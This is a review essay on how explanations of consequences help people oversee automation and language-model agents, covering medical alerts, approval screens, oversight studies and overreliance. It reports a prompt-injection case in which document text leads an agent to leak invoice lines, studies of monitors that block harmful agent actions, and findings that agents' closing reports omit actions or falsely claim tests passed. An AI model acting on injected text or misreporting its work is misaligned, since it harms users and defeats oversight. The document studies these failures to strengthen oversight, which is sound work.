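Reviews disagree about how much transparency helps, partly because they cover different studies. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* summarises a meta-analysis of 89 experiments by Sargent and colleagues, which found that transparency reduced errors and improved speed, trust and situation awareness, but also that people may rely too much on a transparent system when it is wrong. In a meta-analysis of ten studies, Rajabiyazdi could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average, but ten varied studies may be too few to detect a moderate benefit.

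A review of research on autonomous ships, *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025), concludes that explanations improve operators' understanding more consistently than their trust. Understanding matters more than trust for interventions, because an operator who understands a system well may have good reason to trust it less.

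Better situation awareness does not guarantee better task performance, because someone can foresee a fire accurately and still send the robot to the wrong place. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate association between the two.

*From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026), the newest broad review, covers 104 experiments and other studies of people working with AI. Since 2020, researchers have moved from demonstrations in controlled settings towards work in which mistakes have serious consequences. Kargarnovin and colleagues conclude that teams work best when people can form accurate expectations of the AI and when information about it doesn't add to their burden. They did not formally grade the studies' quality, and they call for research that follows teams over time in real settings.

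Testing professionals is harder than testing students, and such studies may still not include an intervention. *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, by van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, tested 34 professional ship navigators, but their task was to interpret what a collision-avoidance system showed them. In medicine, unlike in these experiments, people who have to act on predictions have been using them for years.

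### Warnings of low blood sugar

People with type 1 diabetes face delays both in lowering and in raising their blood glucose. The insulin they inject keeps working for hours, and sugar they eat takes about 15 minutes to raise their glucose. If it falls too low, they can become confused or lose consciousness.

The Dexcom G6, a glucose sensor worn on the skin, alerts the wearer when it predicts that glucose will fall below 55 mg/dL within 20 minutes. Suppose a person's level is 95, which is normal, and is falling by 2 every minute. It will reach 55 in 20 minutes. Sugar takes 15 minutes to start working, so the person has 5 minutes to eat some. An ordinary alarm set at 70 would sound after 12.5 minutes, leaving only 7.5 minutes for the sugar to work.

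An insulin pump can also act on the prediction itself. *Predictive Low-Glucose Suspend Reduces Hypoglycemia* (Forlenza et al., 2018) tested a pump that paused insulin when it predicted low glucose 30 minutes ahead. In this field trial, 103 people spent three weeks at home with this function and three weeks without it, in random order. The median share of time below 70 mg/dL was 2.6% with the function and 3.2% without it.

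This is strong evidence that a short-term prediction can improve an outcome, because the order was random and the participants were living their normal lives. But the pump acted on the prediction automatically, so the trial did not test an explanation or a human decision. When a sensor only gives an alert, the wearer has to notice it, believe it and eat something while still feeling well.

### Warnings of sepsis

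In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early antibiotics can save lives, but sepsis at first looks like many milder illnesses. Hospitals use software that monitors patients' records and warns staff when the risk is high.

Early-warning software can seem to give plenty of time when it is tested on past records. *A targeted real-time early warning score (TREWScore) for septic shock* (Henry, Hager and colleagues, 2015) reports a score that identified patients a median of 28 hours before septic shock, the most dangerous stage of sepsis. That figure measures how early a warning could have appeared, but it doesn't show whether anyone would have acted on it.

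A widely used system did much worse in an independent check on hospital data. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong et al., 2021) examined an early version of a model sold by Epic, a supplier of medical records software. Across 38,455 hospital stays, the model flagged 18% and still missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only 7% of the patients with sepsis were both flagged by the model and not treated in time by staff. The model either missed the rest or flagged patients whom staff had already treated.

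Staff paid much more attention to TREWS, a later system built on the 2015 work. Two 2022 field studies followed its use at five hospitals. Henry and colleagues reported that doctors and other qualified staff evaluated 89% of its alerts and confirmed 38% of those they evaluated. Patients with sepsis had their first antibiotics ordered a median of 1.85 hours sooner when staff confirmed the alert within three hours than when staff did not.

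Adams and colleagues studied deaths among 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when staff confirmed the alert within three hours than when they did not. Every patient in the comparison had an alert, and alerts were not assigned at random. Staff may have responded faster to patients whose sepsis was easier to recognise, or on less busy wards, and the adjustment can't remove every such difference.

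*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival* (Boussina et al., 2024) compared patients before and after two emergency departments introduced the COMPOSER model. The in-hospital death rate from sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points, and the share of patients who received the full recommended set of treatments rose by 5 percentage points. This comparison avoids sorting patients by how quickly staff responded, but other changes over the same period could have contributed to these improvements.

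None of these sepsis studies compared the same warning with and without an explanation, so any benefit could come from knowing that a patient is at risk, from seeing the reasons, or from a procedure that requires somebody to respond. The warnings also predict the patient's likely outcome, not how much worse it would be to give antibiotics in three hours than now. A hospital could test whether adding that information helps by sending the same alerts to all wards and including a sentence about the harm of waiting in a randomly chosen half of the wards.

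### Which results apply to explanations in words?

The reasons for calculating the delay for the person apply to any format. A helmsman who reads "Straighten the rudder now to finish at 60 degrees" gets the same information as one who sees it drawn, and the glucose alert works as a few words on a phone. Both messages turn a later outcome into an action to take now, while the current reading still looks harmless.

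The improvements in speed may not apply to written consequence explanations. They came from bars, symbols and images that people could take in at a glance, and Gegoff and colleagues note that other vehicle studies used complex graphics or text that may have burdened people more. The professionals in the triage study found forecasts useful as figures but skipped longer explanations. Unlike a predictor display, which keeps updating, a written explanation also goes out of date while the leader is reading it.

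The tendency to agree with a transparent adviser probably applies when the adviser explains itself in words, and fluent text might strengthen it. None of these experiments compared text that argues for the agent's plan with text that describes the harms of both options.

In the sepsis results, patients did better where staff responded to alerts within hours. This applies to the rescue robot whatever format its warnings take, so a fire service that adopts it should decide who has to answer the warnings and how quickly, as well as what they contain.

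The robot could also combine pictures with words. It could draw the fire's expected edge on the floor plan and give the leader a slider for the time of the order. Moving the slider from minute 5 to minute 10 would change the stairwell from clear to burning. The robot would then need words only for what is hard to draw, such as the risk to a victim upstairs.

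## Does explaining consequences help people oversee language-model agents?

A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model to plan a task and carries it out with tools such as a web browser, a file editor or an email account. As a common safeguard, the agent pauses before a risky action and asks the user to approve it. In the most direct test so far, people approved fewer harmful actions when the request explained what the action would lead to. But most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and it is uncertain whether explaining the consequence helped further.

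### Why a harmless-looking step can do harm

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor only the totals. Misleading text in a supplier's document leads the agent to copy individual invoice lines into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The user has allowed messages to this auditor and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that approving it would break the instruction to send only totals.

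Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, because people can recognise it only by connecting the request to earlier steps. People can see a local violation, such as sending a file to a forbidden recipient, in the request itself.

This user needs different help than the rescue leader does. The leader has to act before a deadline. The agent waits for this user's answer, so the user has enough time and can prevent the leak completely by refusing to send the file, but doesn't know what is in it. If the agent had instead asked for approval when it copied the invoice lines, the user would have had to foresee that it would later send them to someone.

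An early mistake can also spoil all the work that follows. An agent that enters the wrong arrival date on a hotel website may then book flights and taxis for the same date. By the time the user checks, some bookings may be impossible to cancel.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that approving a general plan does not prevent such mistakes, because the user can't see the details of later steps. It adds that an agent that asks only after doing something irreversible has notified the user but given them no control.

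### How closely do people check?

Users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 97% of its requests to carry out an action, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of these actions are probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't prove users are careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. They may examine plans more closely because a plan shows where the work is heading, or they may simply have more opinions about a plan than about a single command.

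A controlled test gives stronger evidence that people overlook danger. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with the agent and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

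The testers had an easy case because the danger was visible in the command and they did not have to remember any earlier steps. On the other hand, they had less to lose in a test environment than in their own projects. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, which it used to justify making the automated check the default. The test shows how badly people do without an explanation of the command's consequences, but it did not include a request with one, so it does not show whether an explanation would help.

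A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks turned off. In an earlier Anthropic study, new users let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder. Blockchain News puts the figure at over 40% for people who had used it about 750 times. These experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. On complex tasks, the agent paused to ask questions more often than people interrupted it, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*.

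Experienced users therefore seem to switch from approving actions in advance to supervising the agent as it works. This can be sensible if they notice problems in time. However, the figures count interventions and do not show how many were correct or how many necessary ones people missed.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers combine four kinds of oversight: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, watching it work, and reviewing the result. Watching closely takes a lot of attention. In the survey reported in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 30.8% of software practitioners said they reviewed changes step by step, and 42.1% said they sometimes cut back on or skipped reading the agent's reasoning because of limited time, fatigue or too much information.

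In a preliminary study of 12 people in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants could describe having supervised an agent less closely, but often did not notice it at the time. People may therefore not know when to ask for an explanation, which is another reason for agents to explain consequences unprompted.

### Working out the combined effect

Hossain and colleagues built an approval screen that connects the pending action to earlier steps for the user. The system behind it works in four stages:

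1. It records every action the agent takes with a tool, including the exact files and recipients involved.
2. It tracks where the contents of each file came from.
3. Before an important action, it works out the combined effect of that action and the earlier steps, and compares this with the user's rule.
4. It shows the user the original rule, the exact action, the combined effect and the recorded steps that support it.

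The tracking follows a cautious rule, which says that a new file inherits the origins of everything the agent read to write it:

origins of new file ⊇ origins of input 1 ∪ origins of input 2 ∪ …

Suppose the agent reads a file of invoice lines and a list of suppliers, then writes report.csv. The system records both as origins of report.csv, even if the agent copied only one line, so it can still trace sensitive data when the agent renames or combines files.

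The system can't determine whether the agent may send the file from the origin of its data alone, because a permitted list of totals also comes from the invoice lines. It also has to check how the agent produced the file. It can then classify the action as allowed, as breaking the rule, or as undetermined because there isn't enough evidence.

In the invoice example, the screen shows that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and that approving the request would send it to the auditor. The user is not told that this breaks the rule and still has to make that judgement. This is a consequence explanation, but only for approving the request, not for refusing it or asking the agent to make a new file.

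The system ignores the agent's own account of its work, because such accounts can omit most of what an agent did. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared coding agents' closing reports with logs of the agents' actions in 5,851 real sessions. In the sessions they could compare, reports mentioned an average of 9.4% of the actions.

The median session contained 59 actions, and a report has to be shorter than the log, so reports left some actions out. When agents had departed from their plans, their reports also tended to resemble the plan more than what they had done. Some agents claimed results without having done the work to support them. For example, one reported that all tests had passed, although its log contained no test run.

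In the invoice example, a report based on the plan might say that the agent prepared a summary for the auditor, which is the mistake the user needs to discover. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied only coding agents and used a language model in place of human readers, so they did not measure how often such reports mislead people. A benchmark in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) measures whether automated monitors can find both important choices that an agent did not show its user and evidence the user can check.

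### Testing the approval screen

Hossain and colleagues tested their screen on 80 unpaid volunteers. Each person used one of four interfaces to judge 12 requests, half of which would have broken the user's rule, for a total of 960 decisions. The scenarios involved email and calendars, shared documents, and purchasing.

| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
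|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Exact details, the user's rule and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last two interfaces gave people the same facts, so comparing them is the most relevant test of consequence explanations. People who saw the combined effect approved 29 of 120 unsafe requests, compared with 39 of 120 for people who had to work it out from the log. Adjusted for factors such as task type and length, the difference was −7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −19.7 to 3.8. The explanation may therefore have prevented many unsafe approvals, made no difference or caused a few.

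With only 20 people per interface, the study was too small to settle the question. If the true rates were 32.5% and 24.2%, an experiment would need about 76 people per interface to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In practice it would need more, because this estimate treats each person's six decisions about unsafe requests as independent.

The larger fall, from 55.0% to 32.5%, came from adding information. Part of that fall may have come from telling people the rule, which the first two interfaces left out. In everyday use, people usually write the rule themselves and might remember it without a reminder. The study therefore can't show how much the log alone would help them.

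People also made decisions faster with the combined-effect screen than with the log, by an estimated 5.4 seconds per decision (interval 0.1 to 11.0 seconds). This suggests that they had to connect fewer of the steps themselves, though they reported about the same workload with either interface. They answered 81.7% of questions about the situation correctly with the combined-effect screen and 76.7% with the log, but that difference was uncertain too.

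### Where the explanation did not help

The explanation made no difference for violations that depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests when shown the log and 7 of 30 when shown the combined effect. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain how information passed through several files, and propose adding a small diagram or a step-by-step account.

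This is a serious gap, because such a screen is meant for chains of steps. The results were more encouraging for long tasks of 12 steps, where people approved 13 of 60 unsafe requests with the combined effect and 20 of 60 with the log. But a long task may not contain a long chain, since a single early step may be all that matters. These groups of scenarios also overlap and are too small for firm conclusions.

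People also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests when shown the combined effect than when shown the log, 103 of 120 compared with 105. The adjusted difference was −1.7 percentage points (interval −10.9 to 7.5). A drop of this size would matter more in real use, where most requests are harmless, than when half of all requests are unsafe.

Suppose only 10 of every 1,000 requests are unsafe and people respond as they did in the study. With the log, they would catch about 6.8 of the unsafe requests and wrongly refuse about 124 legitimate ones. With the combined effect, they would catch 7.6 and wrongly refuse about 140. In practice, people would probably get used to approving requests and so refuse fewer of both kinds.

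The volunteers also saw only correct explanations. To find out how well the system can produce them, Hossain and colleagues tested its monitor separately on 120 points at which an agent was about to break a rule. It recognised 89.2% of them, including 95.0% of local violations and 86.2% of cumulative ones. When it did not track where files came from, it recognised only 60.0% of the cumulative violations.

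The monitor can also block actions without asking anyone. With blocking on, one agent carried out harmful actions in 6 of 120 hostile scenarios instead of 52, and a second agent did so in 7 instead of 58. Each agent completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks. Both agents used small language models, and the researchers had complete records of what the agents did, which real software may not provide.

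Hossain and colleagues therefore recommend letting the monitor handle clear cases and asking people only about uncertain ones. People would then receive fewer requests, which might keep them more attentive. But the screen would have to show them what is missing from the record, and the study did not test how well people decide uncertain cases.

### Showing people what the agent did

Displays that summarise an agent's earlier steps can make people faster without making them better at finding mistakes. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of 12 people each with Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and writes code.

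In the first study, people and the agent worked out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. They got the answer wrong in 10 of 12 completed attempts. In six cases, the agent could not find the youth price, so it made an estimate. Only three of the six participants noticed. The estimate appeared among many other steps, much like the copied lines in the invoice example.

The researchers then tried three ways of summarising the agent's work. When the agent's answer was wrong, people noticed 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process seemed reasonable. The tasks differed between displays, so differences in task difficulty may explain some of the gap.

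In the final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added the list of requirements and assumptions to the agent's full record and linked the two. Participants checked finished answers with either the new display or the original one.

| Measure | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Time taken when they found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
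| Confidence when they missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Judging from the reported averages, people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. The new display improved accuracy slightly, only because people accepted two correct answers that they had rejected with the original display. When people missed a wrong answer with the new display, they were more confident that it was right.

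The display added green check marks to requirements the agent had classified as met, even when they were not. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues think these marks may have increased people's confidence. Hossain and colleagues avoid this problem in part by stating an action's effect without declaring the action safe. Their participants' confidence matched their accuracy better when they saw the combined effect than when they saw the log, but the measure of this match also improves when people make fewer mistakes.

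Neither of the new displays in these two studies predicted events far into the future. Participants in the aquarium study judged a finished answer, and volunteers in the approval study judged an action they could still prevent. A wrong answer about passes does no harm until someone relies on it to buy passes, so a more useful display might read, "This total uses an estimated child's price. If you buy passes now, you may lose money."

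### When to ask for confirmation

People get tired if an agent asks them to check every step, but if it asks only at the end, it may have spent half an hour building on a mistake. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) developed a method for placing checks in between. They first watched eight people supervise agents. Most of the eight looked at the result and, if it was wrong, went through the steps from the beginning to find the first mistake. They then told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid the rest.

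The method estimates how long each part of this routine takes and how likely the agent is to make a mistake at each step. It then chooses the checks that minimise the expected total time.

Suppose a task has ten steps of 20 seconds each and the agent makes a mistake at step 2. If the user checks only at the end, the agent must redo nine steps, which takes 180 seconds. If the user checks after step 5, the agent must redo only four steps, which takes 80 seconds. But if the mistake comes at step 9, the check after step 5 finds nothing and only adds time.

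In a test with 48 people, tasks took an average of 229 seconds with the extra checks, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds with a single check at the end. With the extra checks, tasks were about 29% shorter when the mistake came early, about the same length when it came in the middle, and 4.5% longer when it came late. Thirty-nine participants preferred the extra checks.

These results support asking early, but the study measured how long it took to finish a task correctly, not whether people prevented harm. The agent could redo any step in the study, but some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest requiring a check before every high-stakes action, however reliable the agent is. That requirement will matter more as agents improve, because a method designed only to save time will schedule fewer checks when mistakes are rare.

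The method also assumes that once a user has confirmed a result, all earlier steps are correct. A cumulative violation breaks this assumption. A user who checks the invoice task just after the agent has written report.csv may see nothing wrong, since nobody has sent the file yet. The method would then look for mistakes only in later steps, although the cause is in a step the user has already confirmed.

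Designers can also make an agent's actions easier to correct afterward. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends drafts, trial runs and recycle bins for deleted items, which all give people more time to intervene. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes another option, in which the agent completes a unit of work and then presents all the changes together. If an agent drafted both the report and the email before asking, the user could see the invoice lines and the recipient at the same time.

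### Watching an agent use a website

Some agents operate a screen as a person would, by clicking and typing. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of whether people could protect such an agent from manipulative website designs, like a box already ticked to share personal data. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator agent doing eight others. They could pause the recording, let it continue or skip the rest to show disagreement.

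The paper reports that people avoided manipulation more often when supervising the agent than when working alone in 14 of 16 tasks, but its table shows better results in only ten, equal results in four and worse results in two. For example, 80% avoided the harmful default settings when supervising, compared with 33% when working alone, though each percentage comes from only about 11 people.

Supervision often worked because people stopped the agent as soon as it did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions, whether or not they recognised the manipulation. They reported noticing nothing manipulative slightly more often when supervising (66% of the time) than when working alone (59%). Several had looked only at what the agent selected and missed the rest of the page.

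Thirteen participants said they had to guess why the agent made its choices, because the screen showed only what it was doing. A consequence explanation could direct their attention to the problem, such as "If I continue, this company will share your data with advertisers." But the agent would first have to notice the ticked box and recognise that it matters. In an earlier part of the study, agents often missed such designs, and some noticed them but carried on because changing the setting would have taken an extra step.

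Tang and colleagues did not test explanations of this kind. Their participants also couldn't correct the agent and then let it continue, so the study shows whether people rejected a bad course of action, but not whether they could steer the agent towards a better one.

### Judging an answer after seeing the outcome

People can also influence an agent by rating its answers, because developers use the ratings to train it. But people usually rate advice before they know whether it was good, so training on these ratings rewards the agent for sounding helpful. For example, if a shop's AI assistant wrongly says that a television has the 8K resolution a customer needs, the customer may give it a high rating and discover the truth only after buying the television.

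Liang, Hu and colleagues (*RLHS*, 2025) propose a remedy called hindsight simulation. After a user makes a decision based on the assistant's answer, a language model simulates what happens next, much as the rescue robot could run its model of the building forward. The evaluator sees this outcome before rating the answer. Because the simulation does not depend on what the assistant said, the assistant can't get a better rating by making the outcome sound better than it is.

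The researchers trained one shopping assistant on immediate ratings and another on ratings given after a simulated outcome. During training, a language model played both the customer and the evaluator. The researchers then tested both assistants with 200 people, who each had to find a product that met a particular requirement. Participants rated the assistant, learned whether anything they had bought met the requirement, and rated the assistant again. Buyers could then keep or return the product.

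| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The benefit is −1 if the customer buys a product that does not meet the requirement and 0 if the customer buys nothing. Otherwise, it is the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid. If a customer pays $1,000 for a suitable product when another was available for $800, the benefit is 0.8.

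Before they knew the outcome, people rated the two assistants almost equally, although one gave much worse advice. For the assistant trained on immediate ratings, people's first ratings were not reliably linked to how much they benefited. Someone who approves an agent's plan because it sounds good could make the same mistake.

The study is good evidence that this kind of training can produce better advice in a simple shop, but it does not show that a forecast helps people intervene. The participants learned a fact about something they had already bought, so their second rating could not change that purchase. During training, evaluators also judge a finished answer with no deadline, and their ratings affect only the assistant's later behavior. A rescue leader has to decide while the outcome is uncertain and work out which order to give to improve it.

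An approval screen could borrow part of the method by simulating what would happen if the user approved the action, refused it or asked for a change. The user would see a forecast instead of a known outcome, and the agent requesting approval could make that forecast too favourable. Liang and colleagues keep the simulation separate from the assistant's answer for a similar reason, and Hossain and colleagues keep their monitor separate from the agent's account of its work. The forecast should likewise come from a system that the agent can't influence.

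## What happens when the explained consequence is wrong, uncertain or one-sided?

A wrong forecast is hard to catch when effects are delayed. The rescue leader has to act before the fire arrives, and if the order works, the team can't observe whether it was needed. Stating probabilities and both sides of a choice may help, but the experiments that tested this did not involve long delays between actions and their effects.

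### Judging a harm that did not happen

Suppose the robot warns that the fire will reach the stairwell. Afterwards, the leader knows whether they redirected the robot and whether the stairwell burned, but not what would have happened if they had chosen differently.

| | Stairwell burns | Stairwell stays clear |
|---|---|---|
| Leader redirected the robot | The danger was real, and the order failed or came too late | Either the order worked or there was never any danger |
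| Leader did nothing | The danger was real | The warning was false |

A leader who follows the warning usually sees a clear stairwell and can't tell whether the trip was needed, whereas a leader who ignores it finds out whether it was right.

A poor forecaster can even look better than a good one. In an invented example, two robots each give 100 warnings, the leader orders a deployment after every warning, and a deployment stops a real fire nine times out of ten. The danger is real in 70 of the first robot's warnings and 20 of the second's, so 7 stairwells burn with the first robot and 2 with the second. The leader sees 93 clear stairwells with the first robot and 98 with the second, although the first wasted 30 deployments and the second wasted 80.

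Investigators can recover some of the missing evidence. Scorch marks on the door next to the stairwell would show that the fire had come that far. In a training simulator, instructors can run the same fire again without the order and show the leader the result.

### Following bad advice

Complacency is the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes without checking it. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), a study for the US Army, tested whether showing people an agent's reasons reduces it. Participants supervised a simulated convoy while watching camera feeds for threats. An agent suggested 18 detours, six of them wrong. Participants could spot the wrong ones because their commander sent messages telling them whether each danger was real.

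One group of participants saw only the agent's suggestion, a second also saw the reason, such as a possible roadside bomb, and a third saw the suggestion, the reason and how many hours old the report was. In the first experiment, the map showed dangers on the current route only. In the second, it also showed dangers on the detour, and the agent's reasons included how much weight it gave each one. Each experiment had 60 participants.

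| Shown with the suggestion | Wrong accepted, of 6 (first experiment) | Right rejected, of 12 (first) | Wrong accepted, of 6 (second) | Right rejected, of 12 (second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.25 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 3.75 |
| Reason | 1.14 | 1.10 | 0.90 | 3.80 |
| Reason and age of report | 2.65 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 3.10 |

In the first experiment, people who saw the reason accepted about a third as many wrong suggestions as people who didn't (p = 0.001). Adding the report's age undid most of this improvement. Wright and colleagues think the age created ambiguity because participants couldn't tell from it how reliable the report was, and that they then deferred to the agent.

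In the second experiment, the reasons made no reliable difference. Participants accepted few wrong suggestions but also rejected three or four of the 12 right ones, so they made fewer correct decisions overall than participants in the first experiment.

The agent gave reasons rather than projected outcomes, and the simulation paused while people decided. The results therefore show how people treat a fallible adviser, but not what happens when thinking uses up the time available to intervene.

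Ratings were a poor guide to which display worked. In the first experiment, the people who accepted the fewest wrong suggestions also gave the agent the lowest scores for trust and usability. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026), the format people picked as best for catching mistakes was the one in which they most often saw mistakes that weren't there. People may also fail to notice a bad explanation. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020), they rated random explanations 4.71 out of 7, compared with 5.37 for sound ones.

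### Do explanations increase overreliance?

Two sets of experiments on overreliance, which means following an agent when it is wrong, seem to contradict each other. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), people judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answered questions from law school admission tests. An AI that was about as accurate as they were gave them recommendations and stated its confidence. When it also explained its answer, people did better if it was right but, in two of the three tasks, worse if it was wrong. These effects largely cancelled out. With beer reviews, people were right 88% of the time with explanations and 89% with confidence scores alone.

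*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) found the opposite in some conditions. Across five studies, 731 people tried to find which of four possible exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. It explained its suggestion with a line showing the route, which passed through a wall if the suggestion was wrong. The line made no difference to overreliance in small and medium mazes but reduced it in the largest ones. The reduction was greater when the explanation was easier to check.

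The two results are consistent if people weigh the effort of checking against the effort of doing the task themselves. Following a line through a huge maze is far quicker than solving the maze, but judging whether a highlighted sentence sums up a beer review takes about as long as reading the review.

In most newer studies, explanations made people accept more advice without helping them judge it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the share of advice that people handled correctly rose from 61.8% to 66.9% when the AI explained its advice and broke it down by type of input. But people simply agreed with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), analyses written by a language model did not significantly change accuracy or reliance.

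Evidence that people can check seems to help them catch an AI's errors better than argument does. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked people to check facts that an AI had extracted from articles. The AI got 30% of the facts wrong. People who saw the three most relevant paragraphs worked faster than people who had the whole article, with similar accuracy. People who saw a language model's explanation were also fast but caught fewer errors. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reports a similar contrast from a large experiment. Explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when they saw sources or when the explanation contradicted itself.

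Teams don't always rely too much on advice. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), question-answering teams missed 3.9% of their chances to benefit from correct advice, while wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started with the right answer.

It is also unclear whether people check advice more carefully when more is at stake. Vasconcelos and colleagues found less overreliance when a correct answer paid more, but participants in *Raising the Stakes* (2025) tended to defer more to wrong advice when the stakes were higher. A fire service shouldn't assume that its leaders will check advice more carefully just because a situation is dangerous.

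### Can anyone check an event that has not happened yet?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the answer. Of the 29 tests of explanations it lists, people and AI together clearly outperformed either alone in only five. Those five, which include the maze studies, were also the only ones in which the explanation allowed verification. The other 24 include the tests that involved predicting stock prices or reoffending.

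A forecast of a fire at minute 20 is one of those predictions. At minute 5, the leader can check the robot's reasoning but not the result. Even if the leader finds an error in the reasoning, the stairs may still be unsafe, just as a maze may still have an exit when the suggested route crosses a wall.

Checking also has to be very fast if help takes long to arrive. In the earlier example with four people at the stairwell, each minute of delay loses 0.28 people on average if the danger is real, and a needless deployment loses 0.5. If one warning in five is false, a perfect check would save 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 people on average, but each minute it takes would lose 0.8 × 0.28 = 0.22. The check is therefore worthwhile only if it takes less than about 27 seconds.

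The robot can name an intermediate sign, something that should happen soon if its forecast is right, such as "The corridor door will be hot by minute 7." Suppose there is a 70% chance that the fire threatens the stairs, and the door gets hot by then in 90% of fires that threaten the stairs and 20% of those that don't. A hot door raises the probability to 91%, and a cool one lowers it to 23%. The leader should read the temperature from a sensor that the robot didn't use for its forecast, since a single faulty sensor could produce both the forecast and its apparent confirmation. The sign also doesn't show whether the order will work.

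A record of past warnings is useful only if it separates cases in which someone intervened from cases in which nobody did. Even then, the evidence builds up slowly. If the robot gives a probability of 80% when the true figure is 60%, a crew would need about 36 warnings that nobody acted on to have an 80% chance of detecting the error. The crew can check forecasts of the temperature two minutes ahead much sooner, often before anyone intervenes, but a robot that predicts well over two minutes may still predict badly over 12.

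If two simulators are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both are wrong in 4% of cases. If they start from the same faulty sensor reading, both could be wrong in close to 20% of cases. The second simulator should therefore start from its own data.

A program that checks another program's answer should ignore the argument for it. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), a small language model approved 57.8% of a set of answers when only 23.2% were right, and approved even more after reading the reasoning behind them. Asking an agent to check its own work is no substitute for a separate check. *TuringSpace* (2026) examined AI models' failed attempts at interactive puzzles, each caused by an early wrong belief. The models questioned that belief in 89.4% of the attempts but gave it up in only 7.5%.

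### Stating how uncertain the forecast is

A single arrival time can make the leader's deadline look safer than it is. Suppose the fire has a 10% chance of arriving at minute 16, 20% at minute 18, 40% at minute 20, 20% at minute 22 and 10% at minute 24. An order takes 12 minutes to work.

| Order given | Order takes effect | Chance of being in time |
|---|---|---|
| Minute 4 | Minute 16 | 100% |
| Minute 6 | Minute 18 | 90% |
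| Minute 8 | Minute 20 | 70% |
| Minute 10 | Minute 22 | 30% |

A leader who hears only "minute 20" will treat minute 8 as the deadline and be too late in three fires out of ten. Giving a range from minute 16 to minute 24 shows the uncertainty but leaves the leader to work out the deadline. The robot could instead say, "If you send me by minute 6, I will be in time nine times out of ten. If you wait until minute 8, I will be in time seven times out of ten."

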